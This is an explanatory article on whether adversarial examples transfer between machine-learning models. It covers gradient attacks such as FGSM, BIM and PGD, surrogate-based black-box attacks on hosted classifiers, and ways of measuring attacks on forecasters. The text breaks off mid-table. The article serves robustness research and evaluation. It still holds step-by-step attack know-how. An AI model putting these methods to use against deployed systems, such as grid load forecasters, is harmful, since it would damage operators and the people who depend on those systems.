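# Do adversarial attacks transfer between models? Evidence from classifiers and forecasters

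## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model makes an error on it. For instance, an attacker might change each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a viewer to notice, causing an image classifier that had recognised the picture to mislabel it. The attacker normally finds these changes by studying one particular model. The example *transfers* if it also causes errors in a model the attacker did not study.

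Transfer matters for security because companies seldom publish the internal details of the models they deploy. If adversarial examples transfer, an attacker can develop them on their own model and then use them against one whose details are secret. Secrecy would be a fair defence if the examples worked only on the model the attacker had studied.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A smaller and newer literature covers forecasters, which are models that predict future numerical values such as electricity load, traffic, weather or prices. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, still describe research on attacks against forecasters as relatively limited.

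### Forecasters and classifiers

A forecaster takes the last L values of a series, called the lookback window, and predicts the next H values, called the horizon. For example, a load forecaster might use the past 168 hours to predict the next 24. If the series records D variables at each step (such as load, temperature and wind speed), Su and colleagues write the forecaster as a map f from ℝ^(L×D) to ℝ^(H×D).

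Training adjusts the parameters of f until its predictions ŷ lie close to the values y that actually followed, over a large number of past windows. The measure of closeness, the loss, is usually the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/H) Σ (ŷ_h − y_h)²,

or the mean absolute error, which averages |ŷ_h − y_h| instead and so gives less weight to a single large miss.

A classifier also takes in a list of numbers, but it returns one label, such as "stop sign", "malware" or the digit 7, from a fixed set. It computes a probability for each label and reports the most probable one. Its loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. A small change to the input either changes the reported label or leaves it the same, whereas a forecast can move by a little or a lot. The standard attacks work on both kinds of model because they need only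 a loss that responds to small changes in the input.

### The perturbation and its budget

An adversarial example is x + δ, where x is the clean input and δ is the perturbation. Without a limit on δ, an attacker could replace the whole input, so researchers set a perturbation budget ε. The two common versions are the L∞ budget, which caps the largest single change by requiring every |δ_i| to be at most ε, and the L2 budget, which caps the overall length of the perturbation, √(Σ δ_i²), at ε.

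The same ε can allow a much larger perturbation under L∞ than under L2. Take a window of 100 values and ε = 0.1. Under L∞, the attacker may move every value by 0.1, which gives a perturbation of L2 length 1. Under L2, the attacker may move one value by 0.1, all of them by 0.01, or something in between. ε is also hard to interpret without the scale of the data, since 0.1 is a large change to a pixel that runs from 0 to 1 but a negligible one to a load in megawatts.

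To use the budget well, the attacker needs to know in which direction to change each input value. The input gradient provides this information. It is a vector with one entry per input value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train neural networks, computes the gradient in a single pass.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The simplest attack uses only the signs of the input gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

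δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Every value moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

Suppose a toy forecaster reads three past loads, oldest first, and predicts the next one as −0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.8x₃. For the window (10, 12, 11) it predicts 11.6. The true value is 11.0, so the error is 0.6. The gradient of the squared error is twice the error times the weights, or (−0.24, 0.48, 0.96), and its signs are (−, +, +). Shifting each reading by only ε = 0.5 in the direction of its sign gives the attacked window (9.5, 12.5, 11.5) and raises the forecast to 12.3. The error more than doubles, from 0.6 to 1.3. Random shifts of the same size would, on average, have left the forecast unchanged.

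An attacker with an L2 budget would divide the gradient by its length and multiply by ε, which preserves the gradient's proportions as well as its signs. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as Fast Gradient L2. In the toy case, it would put most of the change on the newest reading, which has the largest weight.

For a linear model like this one, the attacker can do no better than a single step. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step in the initial direction can overshoot or go the wrong way. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the single step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) takes a step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. After each step, it clips every value to within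 ε of the original.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same loop from a random starting point inside the budget. "Projection" is the general term for moving a point that has left the budget back inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points but reached nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. The conjecture concerns harm to the model whose gradients the attacker uses and does not extend to other models.

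These attacks needed little change to work on forecasters. A window of readings replaced the image, and squared error replaced cross-entropy. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, ran FGSM and BIM on networks that predicted a household's power use from seven measured variables. They set ε = 0.2 for both attacks and gave BIM 200 steps of 0.001, just enough to reach that limit. For one hour, their convolutional network forecast 2.10 kW from clean data, 1.36 kW after FGSM and 0.37 kW after BIM. For another hour, the forecast rose from 4.51 kW on clean data to 5.24 kW after FGSM and 6.94 kW after BIM. The effect was smaller over the whole test set, where the network's root mean squared error grew by 19.9% under FGSM and 25.9% under BIM.

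### Any error, or a chosen one

In that experiment, the forecast fell at one hour and rose at another because the attack was untargeted, meaning it was designed only to cause errors. A targeted attack is designed to produce an output the attacker chose in advance.

For classifiers, the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks can determine whether an attack is useful. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that on ImageNet, a large photo collection with many similar categories, an untargeted attack may only cause the model to misclassify one breed of sled dog as another. They therefore also tested an attack that pushes each image towards the label the model rates least likely, which produces larger errors, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. The attacker adjusts the image to lower the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

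Someone attacking a forecaster can do the same by minimising the distance between the forecast and a value they choose. A looser aim is to push the forecast in one direction as far as the budget allows, which would suit a trader who profits only when a predicted price is too high. In an attack of this kind described by Su and colleagues, the loss is the forecast multiplied by +1 or −1.

### What the attacker can see

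The attacks described so far are white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's parameters to compute its input gradient. This is the natural setting for developers testing their own systems, and it shows roughly how much damage an attack can do with a given budget.

A query attack needs less information about the model. The attacker sends inputs to the model and uses the outputs to build the perturbation, for instance by changing the input slightly in various directions and recording how the output changes. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), the attacker does not know the model's architecture, training procedure, or data. The drawback is the number of queries, which can cost money and attract attention.

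A transfer attack involves two models. The *target* is the one that the attacker wants to harm, and the *surrogate* is one that the attacker can inspect. The recipe has three steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate that does the same job as the target, by downloading one or training one.
2. Compute δ on the surrogate with FGSM, PGD or any other white-box method.
3. Add δ, unchanged, to the input that the target will read.

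Suppose the toy forecaster above is the surrogate, and the target predicts 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.7x₃. On the clean window the target forecasts 11.1, an error of 0.1. On the window perturbed to attack the surrogate, it forecasts 11.5, an error of 0.5. A white-box attack on the target would have raised all three readings and brought the error to 0.6. The surrogate's perturbation has the wrong sign for the oldest reading, where the two models' weights have opposite signs, but the right sign for the two readings that the target weights most heavily. It therefore adds 0.4 to the target's error, four-fifths of what the white-box attack would add, without any access to the target.

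In practice, one attack can combine these levels of access. For example, an attacker may query the target to collect training data for the surrogate. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, nonetheless puts white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks.

The word "transfer" also applies whether the two models are similar or very different. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes transfer between two models of the same general kind, such as two neural networks, transfer between different learning techniques, and transfer between models that perform different tasks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow defined a measure of transfer for classifiers. It counts the inputs x for which adding a perturbation δ, computed for each x using model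 f, changes the answer of a second model f′, that is, for which f′(x) ≠ f′(x + δ). A high count means strong transfer from f to f′.

### How researchers came upon it

The use of surrogate models in attacks slightly predates the discovery that made it famous. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker trying to get a malicious PDF past a malware detector. Their attacker with "limited knowledge" knows the type of classifier but has neither its parameters nor its training data. She gathers similar files, trains a surrogate classifier on them and follows its gradient. They added that she would do better to label the files by querying the real detector. Some transfer was to be expected because the surrogate was built to imitate the target, using the same type of classifier and data from the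 same source.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adversarial examples also worked on networks that nobody had built as imitations. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves, then trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. They searched for the smallest perturbations, in L2 length, that would make the first network misclassify every test image. The second network misclassified 26.2% of the resulting images, and the third, which had seen none of the same training data, misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of about the same strength caused error rates of roughly 2.5% in both.

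A rate of 5.9% is weak evidence of a security threat. The researchers found stronger evidence when they kept the directions of the perturbations but enlarged them from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1. Error rates then rose to 98% for the second network and 43% for the third, while noise of the same strength still caused error rates under 3%. The directions transferred much better than the exact examples because a smallest-possible perturbation stops just past the point where the first model changes its answer, and a second model is unlikely to change its answer at exactly the same point.

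Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation a year later. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an FGSM perturbation changes the output by εmn. This effect grows with n while the limit on the change to each value stays fixed, so tiny changes to hundreds of values can add up to a large change in the output. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Transfer then follows if models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, because a perturbation harms any model whose input gradient points in broadly the same direction. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a clean image to its FGSM version crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, whereas the argument assumes a single one. FGSM still works, but confidence in this explanation has weakened somewhat.

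In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer to attack a model whose internals they could not see. The target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically and hosted on its own servers. It returned only labels. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, used the target to label them, and trained a small surrogate model on the results. They then made a new image from each existing one by changing it slightly in the direction to which the surrogate was most sensitive, labelled the new images with the target, and retrained the surrogate. They did this six times, doubling the set each time, and ended with 6,400 images.

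The resulting surrogate was poor, with 67% accuracy on test digits against the target's 94.97%, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM examples computed on it. When the researchers started from 150 MNIST test images instead of their own drawings, the figure rose to 84.24%. A surrogate evidently doesn't have to be accurate to produce examples that transfer. However, the perturbation budget was large, at ε = 0.3 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, and the researchers knew exactly what task the target performed because they had uploaded its training data themselves. The follow-up by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow reported similar rates against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, with only 800 queries each.

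## How is transfer measured when the output is a number?

The standard measure of transfer between classifiers is the fooling rate, which is, of the adversarial images that fool the surrogate, the fraction that also fool the target. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure. It works because each image either fools a classifier or doesn't. Forecasters are nearly always somewhat wrong, so saying that an attack transferred to one means little without a scale for judging the extra error.

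### Three scales and one example

Suppose a grid operator uses a forecaster to predict the load one hour ahead. Two attackers without access to it compute perturbations with the same budget, one on surrogate A and the other on surrogate B. For comparison, the operator runs a white-box attack on the forecaster. All values in this invented example are in megawatts.

| Hour | True load | Clean forecast | After attack from A | After attack from B | After white-box attack |
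|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 108 | 106 | 112 |
| 2 | 120 | 117 | 112 | 114 | 108 |
| 3 | 90 | 96 | 91 | 99 | 104 |
| 4 | 110 | 111 | 113 | 113 | 120 |
| Mean absolute error | – | 3 | 5 | 6 | 12 |

*Percentage degradation*, which Su and colleagues report, is the rise in error as a share of the clean error:

degradation = (error after attack − clean error) / clean error × 100%.

The attack from A raises the error from 3 to 5, a degradation of 67%. The degradation is 100% for the attack from B and 300% for the white-box attack.

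The *transfer ratio* is the error the transfer attack adds divided by the error the white-box attack adds. It is 2/9, or 0.22, for A and 3/9, or 0.33, for B. A ratio of 1 would mean that the attacker could add as much error without access to the target as with it.

With a *success threshold*, researchers can count successful attacks on forecasters as they do for classifiers. Su and colleagues call a perturbation adversarial if the model's error is at most ξ before the attack and above γ after it. The limit ξ excludes windows that the model already forecasts badly, much as Yu and colleagues tested only photographs that all their surrogates classified correctly.

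With ξ = 4 and γ = 7 in the example, hour 3 drops out because its clean error is 6. On the other three hours, the attack from A succeeds twice and the attack from B never does, although B does more damage on average. If the operator has 7 MW of spare capacity to absorb a bad forecast, A is the more dangerous surrogate. With γ = 5, however, both attacks would succeed twice. A threshold is informative only if it comes from a practical limit like the spare capacity, and Su and colleagues give no values for their thresholds.

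### The true future or the clean forecast

All of these figures measure error as distance from the load that actually followed, which an attacker does not know when computing the attack. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the model's own clean forecast in place of the true load. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the same in its untargeted attacks, which push the forecast away from its original value. In a transfer attack, the attacker would use the surrogate's clean forecast. Su and colleagues instead define their attack loss with the true values, which nobody would have at the time of the attack.

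With this substitution, the attack has to start from a random point inside the budget, as PGD does. At the clean input, the squared distance between the forecast and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and FGSM would produce no perturbation.

Once the true loads are known, an evaluator can measure an attack's effect from either the clean forecast or the truth, and the choice can reverse a ranking. In the example, the attack from A moves the four forecasts by 6, 5, 5 and 2 MW, an average of 4.5 MW, while the attack from B moves them by an average of 3 MW. A is therefore the stronger attack when measured from the clean forecast, but it adds less error relative to the truth, an average of 2 MW compared with 3 MW for B. The rankings differ because the attack from A pushed the forecast for hour 3, which was too high, down towards the true load. A surrogate can err on the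 opposite side of the truth from the target, so its perturbations sometimes reduce the target's error. Changing the reference also raises A's transfer ratio from 0.22 to 0.5.

This disagreement is limited, because an attack that moves a forecast by more than twice its clean error must increase the error against the truth, whichever way the forecast moves. The choice of reference therefore matters most when attacks have small effects. Error against the truth better measures harm to the forecast's user, while distance from the clean forecast measures the attacker's influence over the model.

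### What distorts the figures

A low clean error inflates percentages. Zhang and colleagues score attacks by *relative error deviation*, or RED, which for an untargeted attack is

RED = (error after attack − clean error) / (clean error + a small constant).

This is percentage degradation written as a fraction, with a constant to prevent division by zero. It makes sense for untargeted attacks only if error is measured from the true value, because the clean forecast's distance from itself is zero. Their pseudocode passes the clean forecast to the formula, but they describe the results as multiples of clean performance, so they presumably measured error from the true value.

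Zhang and colleagues warn that RED can look alarming even when the attacked forecast is still acceptable. They tested TimesFM, a time-series foundation model (a forecaster pretrained on many series and used on new ones without further training). Under PGD, its average RED was 38.3 on weather data and 14.6 on data from cloud-computing operations. Its clean errors were 0.05 and 0.91, as fractions of the average size of the series. Multiplying RED by clean error gives added errors of roughly 1.9 and 13, so the cloud data had about seven times as much added error despite its lower RED. Short-term forecasts also usually had higher RED than long-term ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because long-term forecasts have larger clean errors. Because RED depends on the clean error, they also plot the absolute error at each budget.

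Percentages also depend on the error measure. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of MSE, so a rise of 18.7% in RMSE is a rise of about 41% in MSE, since 1.187² ≈ 1.41. Mode and Hoque reported RMSE and Su and colleagues report MSE, so comparing their percentages directly underrates Mode and Hoque's older attacks. The conversion works for one test set but not for an average of percentages over several. No such conversion exists between MSE and MAE, and an attack can even raise one while lowering the other. In one of Su and colleagues' transfer tests, a road-traffic forecaster's MSE fell by 0.1% while its MAE rose by 1.5%.

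MSE and MAE compare a forecast with the truth one time step at a time. If a model predicts a peak of the right height an hour late, they count one error at the hour of the real peak and another at the hour of the predicted one. *Dynamic time warping* is a distance between two series that tolerates shifts and changes of scale, as *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) explains. *TSFAdv*, a paper on query attacks against forecasters, considers point-by-point errors ambiguous, so it uses dynamic time warping together with a measure of misaligned slopes. Warping helps to detect a changed shape, but it would understate the effect of an attack that only delays the peak, and that delay could matter a great deal to a grid operator.

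A transfer ratio can look high simply because the white-box attack in its denominator is weak. Su and colleagues tested BIM on iTransformer, a transformer-based forecaster, using electricity-consumption data. BIM raised the model's MSE by 5.8% when run on it directly and by 9.7% when the perturbations were computed on a different model. The transfer ratio would be 1.7, which suggests that BIM works better without access to the target. However, the researchers required each reading to carry the same perturbation in every window that contains it, and they adapted BIM to this rule by picking one window's value at random. Their own attack, designed for the rule, raised iTransformer's MSE by 55.6% with full access. Using that figure as the denominator lowers BIM's ratio to 0.17.

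More access to the target does not guarantee a stronger attack either. Zhang and colleagues attacked TimeMoE, another foundation model, with PGD, which uses the model's gradients, and with SimBA, which only queries the model, trying random directions and keeping the steps that help. On sales data, the average RED was 0.08 for PGD and 0.71 for SimBA, perhaps because the model's structure disrupts its gradients. The denominator should therefore be the harm done by the most harmful attack anyone can find for the target within the budget, whatever its method.

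Finally, an evaluator needs to know how much harm random noise of the same size would do. The toy target from the previous section, 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.7x₃, had an error of 0.1 before the transfer attack and 0.5 after it, so its squared error rose by 0.24. Randomly moving each reading up or down by the same 0.5 would leave the forecast unchanged on average but raise the squared error by an average of 0.135, so random noise would account for more than half of the apparent transfer. Noise matters less in longer windows, where random shifts largely cancel. In a linear model with n equal weights, an attack moves the forecast about √n times as far as typical noise of the same size, which is roughly ten times for 96 readings.

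Liu and colleagues compared a query attack with Gaussian noise on forecasters built from large language models. On hourly data from electricity transformers, a forecaster based on GPT-3.5 had an MSE of 0.073 on clean inputs, 0.077 with noise and 0.085 under attack, so noise alone added a third as much error as the attack. For Time-LLM, a forecaster based on GPT-2, MSE was higher with noise than under attack (0.102 against 0.099), but MAE was lower (0.231 against 0.248). Su and colleagues compared nine attacks but did not include random noise, so some of the smaller effects in their transfer tests may have little to do with the surrogate.

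The noise must also match the perturbation in size. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only about 58% of the L2 length of an FGSM perturbation with the same budget, so comparing against it makes the attack look better than it is. Randomly flipping the signs of the perturbation gives a fairer comparison.

### Forecasts that come with probabilities

Many forecasters predict a range of outcomes instead of a single number. One common form is a quantile: the 0.9 quantile is the value that the load should stay below nine times out of ten. *Quantile loss* scores a prediction ŷ for quantile level q as

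q(y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and (1 − q)(ŷ − y) otherwise.

If the predicted 0.9 quantile is 130 MW, the pinball loss is 9 when the true load is 140 MW and 1 when it is 120 MW. An operator who sets reserves by this quantile would care most about attacks that lower it.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, assesses the whole distribution. Let F(z) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most z. Then

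CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the true value y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. CRPS equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1, and for a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can reveal damage that mean absolute error (MAE) misses. Suppose the true load is 100 MW and the clean forecast gives equal chances to 98 and 102 MW. The forecast's cumulative probability is one half between those values, so CRPS is 4 × (½)² = 1 MW. If an attack spreads the two outcomes to 80 and 120 MW, CRPS rises to 10 MW, but the mean forecast is still 100 MW and its absolute error is still zero.

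Zhang and colleagues estimated CRPS from 100 samples and found that it ranked the models' robustness much as absolute error did. But three of their six models make single-number forecasts, for which CRPS could add little.

### Transfer towards a chosen forecast

The right reference for a targeted attack is the trajectory the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues construct this trajectory from the clean forecast ŷ_h as a·ŷ_h + c(h). Setting a = 2 and c = 0 doubles the forecast, a negative a flips its sign, and a c that grows with h adds a drift. They reverse the sign of RED so it measures the share of the distance to the trajectory the attack has closed. If the attacker wants 122 MW and the forecast moves from 102 to 108, the distance shrinks from 20 to 14 and the score is 0.3. A score of 1 means the forecast has reached the trajectory, and a negative score means it has moved further away.

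An attack can severely damage forecasts and still have a negative score. When Zhang and colleagues used PGD to shift only the last quarter of the horizon, the foundation model UniTS scored −6.2 on average, meaning its forecasts ended about seven times as far from the target trajectory as they began. An increase in ordinary error therefore doesn't show whether the attacker controlled the forecast. Liu and colleagues steered forecasts towards random noise but measured the result as error against the true values, so their figures show disruption but not how closely the forecasts followed the chosen noise.

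In a transfer attack, a trajectory built from the surrogate's forecast may differ from one built from the target model's forecast. The evaluator should therefore fix the trajectory in advance and measure how close the target model's clean forecast already was to it.

### What a sound report states

A sound report gives four errors for each pair of surrogate and target: on clean inputs, after random noise, after the transfer attack and after the strongest known attack on the target. It gives these in absolute terms, so readers can calculate percentages and ratios. It also identifies the error measure and the references used by the attacker and the evaluator. If it counts successes, it gives the source of the thresholds and the number of windows that qualified.

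Studies also define the perturbation budget differently. Su and colleagues allow changes of up to 10% of each reading, Liu and colleagues use 2% of a dataset's mean, and Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input window. The same ε would mean something different in each case, so a report should also express the perturbation in the units of the data. Results at several budgets and for individual model pairs are more useful than one average. Yu and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, changing the models or the budget could change which attack transferred best.

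## How well do attacks carry between families of classifiers?

A model family is a group of models with the same basic architecture, such as convolutional networks or decision trees. An attacker seldom knows which family a hidden target belongs to, so it matters whether examples computed on one family also fool another. Researchers have tested this with classifiers of handwritten digits, photographs, loan applications, web addresses and medical records. Transfer is usually stronger within a family than between families, but the gap depends heavily on the attack, the budget and which of the two models is the surrogate.

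### Handwritten digits

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues compared five kinds of classifier on MNIST. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine score each possible digit by a weighted sum of the pixels. The decision tree applies a series of thresholds to individual pixels, and the nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the training images closest to it. The fifth, a convolutional neural network, slides small filters across the image.

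To measure transfer within each kind of classifier, the researchers split the training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. They then perturbed all 10,000 test images against each model, using ε = 0.3 for FGSM attacks. Examples computed on one logistic regression model fooled the other logistic regression models more than 94% of the time. The rate was at least 49% between neural networks. Transfer was lower within the other three kinds, which they attributed to the wide margins of support vector machines and the lack of usable gradients in decision trees and nearest-neighbour models.

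The test of transfer between kinds of classifier used one model of each kind, trained on the full training set. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples computed on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were computed on. A majority vote of all five models gave limited protection: it still misclassified 44.14% of the examples from logistic regression.

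The highest of these rates, between logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, is not very surprising because both models are linear, though they learn their weights differently. The lowest rates need careful interpretation. The researchers matched the average size of the perturbations for most surrogates, but those computed on the decision tree were only about a tenth as large, so they would have transferred poorly to any target.

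### Photographs, and a label of the attacker's choice

ImageNet classifiers are much larger than digit classifiers and choose among 1,000 labels. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested five of them, all convolutional: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Liu, Chen and colleagues took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and optimised perturbations against each network over 100 steps. Every example fooled the network it was made for. The other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the examples, depending on the pair of networks, and Gaussian noise caused far fewer errors.

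These perturbations were large, with a root mean square change of about 23 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. When the researchers kept the change below 2, the examples still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly, much like the smallest possible perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST.

Attacks did not clearly transfer better between similar architectures in these tests. ResNet-50 misclassified 82% of the examples computed on ResNet-152 and 79% of those computed on ResNet-101, but also 83% of those computed on VGG-16. The direction of transfer made more difference, as GoogLeNet misclassified 89% of the examples computed on ResNet-152, while ResNet-152 misclassified only 61% of those computed on GoogLeNet.

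Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred. The researchers chose a wrong label for each photograph, far in meaning from the right one, and optimised the perturbation until the surrogate gave that label. The other networks gave it for only 0% to 4% of the examples. Larger perturbations did not help, and the rate never exceeded 10% even when the researchers counted every case where the chosen label was among a network's top five.

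An untargeted example only has to leave the region of inputs that the target model labels correctly, and it can do so in many directions. A targeted example is harder to transfer because it has to land where both models give the label the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that each network gave on a flat slice of the input space around one photograph, spanned by VGG-16's gradient direction and a random direction. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the slice. A one-step attack searches along a single line, so it will rarely reach the label the attacker wants, and in these tests one-step targeted attacks mostly failed even on the surrogate.

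Targeted examples did transfer when the researchers computed them on four networks at once, by raising the chosen label's probability in the average of the four outputs. The fifth network, which was not used in the attack, gave the chosen label for between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50) of the examples. This took larger perturbations, with a root mean square change of about 30. The untargeted version of the attack fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time with a change of about 17.

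They also sent examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and label set they did not know. Of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the photograph, but only 2% received labels close to the attacker's choice. With several networks as surrogates, the figures rose to 76% and 18%. The researchers judged relatedness themselves, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but targeted examples caused errors far more often than they produced labels close to the intended one.

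### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

All five of those networks were convolutional, so they built their answers from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into square patches and uses *attention*, a calculation of how much weight to give every other patch when processing each one. As ViTs spread after 2020, researchers could test transfer between two accurate but very different designs.

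Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, compared ViTs with two groups of convolutional networks, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiTs). Like ViTs, BiTs train on a very large image collection before training on the final task. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly and tried FGSM, PGD and a variant of BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. They reported the highest of the three transfer rates. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the budget was ε = 0.031 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.062 for ImageNet.

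The table shows some of their results, as the percentage of examples the target misclassified. The smaller and larger ResNets are ResNet-56 and ResNet-164 for the CIFAR datasets, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 for ImageNet.

| Surrogate | Target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | 88.9 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| ViT-L-16 | ViT-B-16 | 78.4 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| Smaller ResNet | Larger ResNet | 87.2 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
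| Larger ResNet | Smaller ResNet | 83.6 | 74.5 | 89.4 |
| Smaller BiT | Larger BiT | 51.4 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| Larger BiT | Smaller BiT | 75.9 | 74.0 | 28.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | Smaller BiT | 42.5 | 47.6 | 40.0 |
| Smaller BiT | ViT-L-16 | 5.7 | 15.5 | 8.4 |
| ViT-L-16 | Smaller ResNet | 13.0 | 9.9 | 43.7 |
| Smaller ResNet | ViT-L-16 | 5.3 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Smaller ResNet | Smaller BiT | 22.5 | 31.4 | 55.3 |
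| Smaller BiT | Smaller ResNet | 7.0 | 4.9 | 24.7 |

Attacks transferred between ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-16, and between the two ResNets, nearly as well as between two separately trained copies of one model, where the rate on CIFAR-10 was 86% to 100%. Transfer between other pairs of ViTs was weaker. On CIFAR-10, examples from ViT-B-16 fooled a hybrid of a ViT and a ResNet only 22.6% of the time. Between families the rate was usually below 50%, and between a ViT and a BiT it depended strongly on which model the examples were made on. In the table, examples from ViT-L-16 fooled the smaller BiT at least 40% of the time, but examples from that BiT fooled ViT-L-16 at most 16% of the time.

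Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found the same asymmetry on ImageNet using only FGSM. Examples from convolutional networks seldom fooled ViTs, while examples from ViTs were more effective against convolutional networks. At large perturbation budgets, ViT examples were sometimes more effective against convolutional networks than examples from other convolutional networks.

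The researchers traced the difference to fine detail. An image's low frequencies carry broad shapes, and its high frequencies carry edges and texture. The researchers attacked each model with PGD at ε = 0.01, then kept only the high or only the low frequencies of the perturbation. With only the high frequencies, ResNet-50 classified 3.3% of images correctly and ViT-B/16 classified 33.4% correctly. With only the low frequencies, the two were almost equal, at 59.0% and 55.8%. A ViT that received its input through convolutional layers was nearly as sensitive to high frequencies as the ResNet, with 7.3% accuracy.

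On this account, perturbations computed on a convolutional network rely on fine patterns that ViTs largely ignore, while ViT perturbations rely on features that both designs use. The filtering experiment supports this only indirectly, because it tested each model only on filtered perturbations computed on that same model. Shao and colleagues present the link between frequency and transfer as an assumption.

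ViTs may also be more robust in general. At a budget of 0.001, a white-box PGD attack left ViT-S/16 with 55.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 28.2%. But robustness alone cannot explain the results of Mahmood and colleagues, because white-box PGD at their much larger budgets left every ViT with less than 2% accuracy. It could still contribute, since a perturbation of the same size is less effective when it was made for another model.

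### What a better attack changes

FGSM and PGD are designed to harm the model that supplies the gradients, and a perturbation can exploit quirks of that model that no other model shares. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass that computes the gradient, so that the perturbation could not exploit how those weights react to the input. They called this Pay No Attention. They also updated only a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step and rewarded perturbations with a larger L2 length.

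The researchers computed adversarial examples on four ViTs with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale and tested them on eight ViTs and four convolutional networks. BIM fooled the other ViTs about 26% of the time on average and the convolutional networks about 14%. The new attack raised these rates to 59% and 43%. BIM with momentum, an older method, achieved much of this gain, reaching 49% and 36%. But when the researchers removed parts of the new attack, they found that each part helped and that the constant attention weights helped most.

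These results are compatible with the earlier studies, in which transfer was weak because of the particular attacks as well as the models. An attack that avoids the surrogate's peculiarities transfers better. Wei and colleagues also used only ViTs as surrogates, so they improved transfer in the direction that was already easier. Their attack narrowed the gap between families, but it still worked better on other ViTs than on convolutional networks.

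Yu and colleagues later tested the opposite direction with improved attacks. Their 2023 study covered 12 attacks, seven surrogates and 18 targets, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255. The targets included two less common kinds of model. In spiking networks, a neuron sends a pulse once its input has built up to a threshold. Dynamic networks process a shrunken image first, then zoom in on parts of it when confidence in the prediction is low.

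The table shows how often examples computed on ResNet-50 fooled some of the other models. The skip gradient method gives more weight to the connections that bypass layers in a ResNet, and linear backpropagation ignores some of the network's non-linear steps when computing the gradient.

| Target | PGD | Skip gradient method | Linear backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
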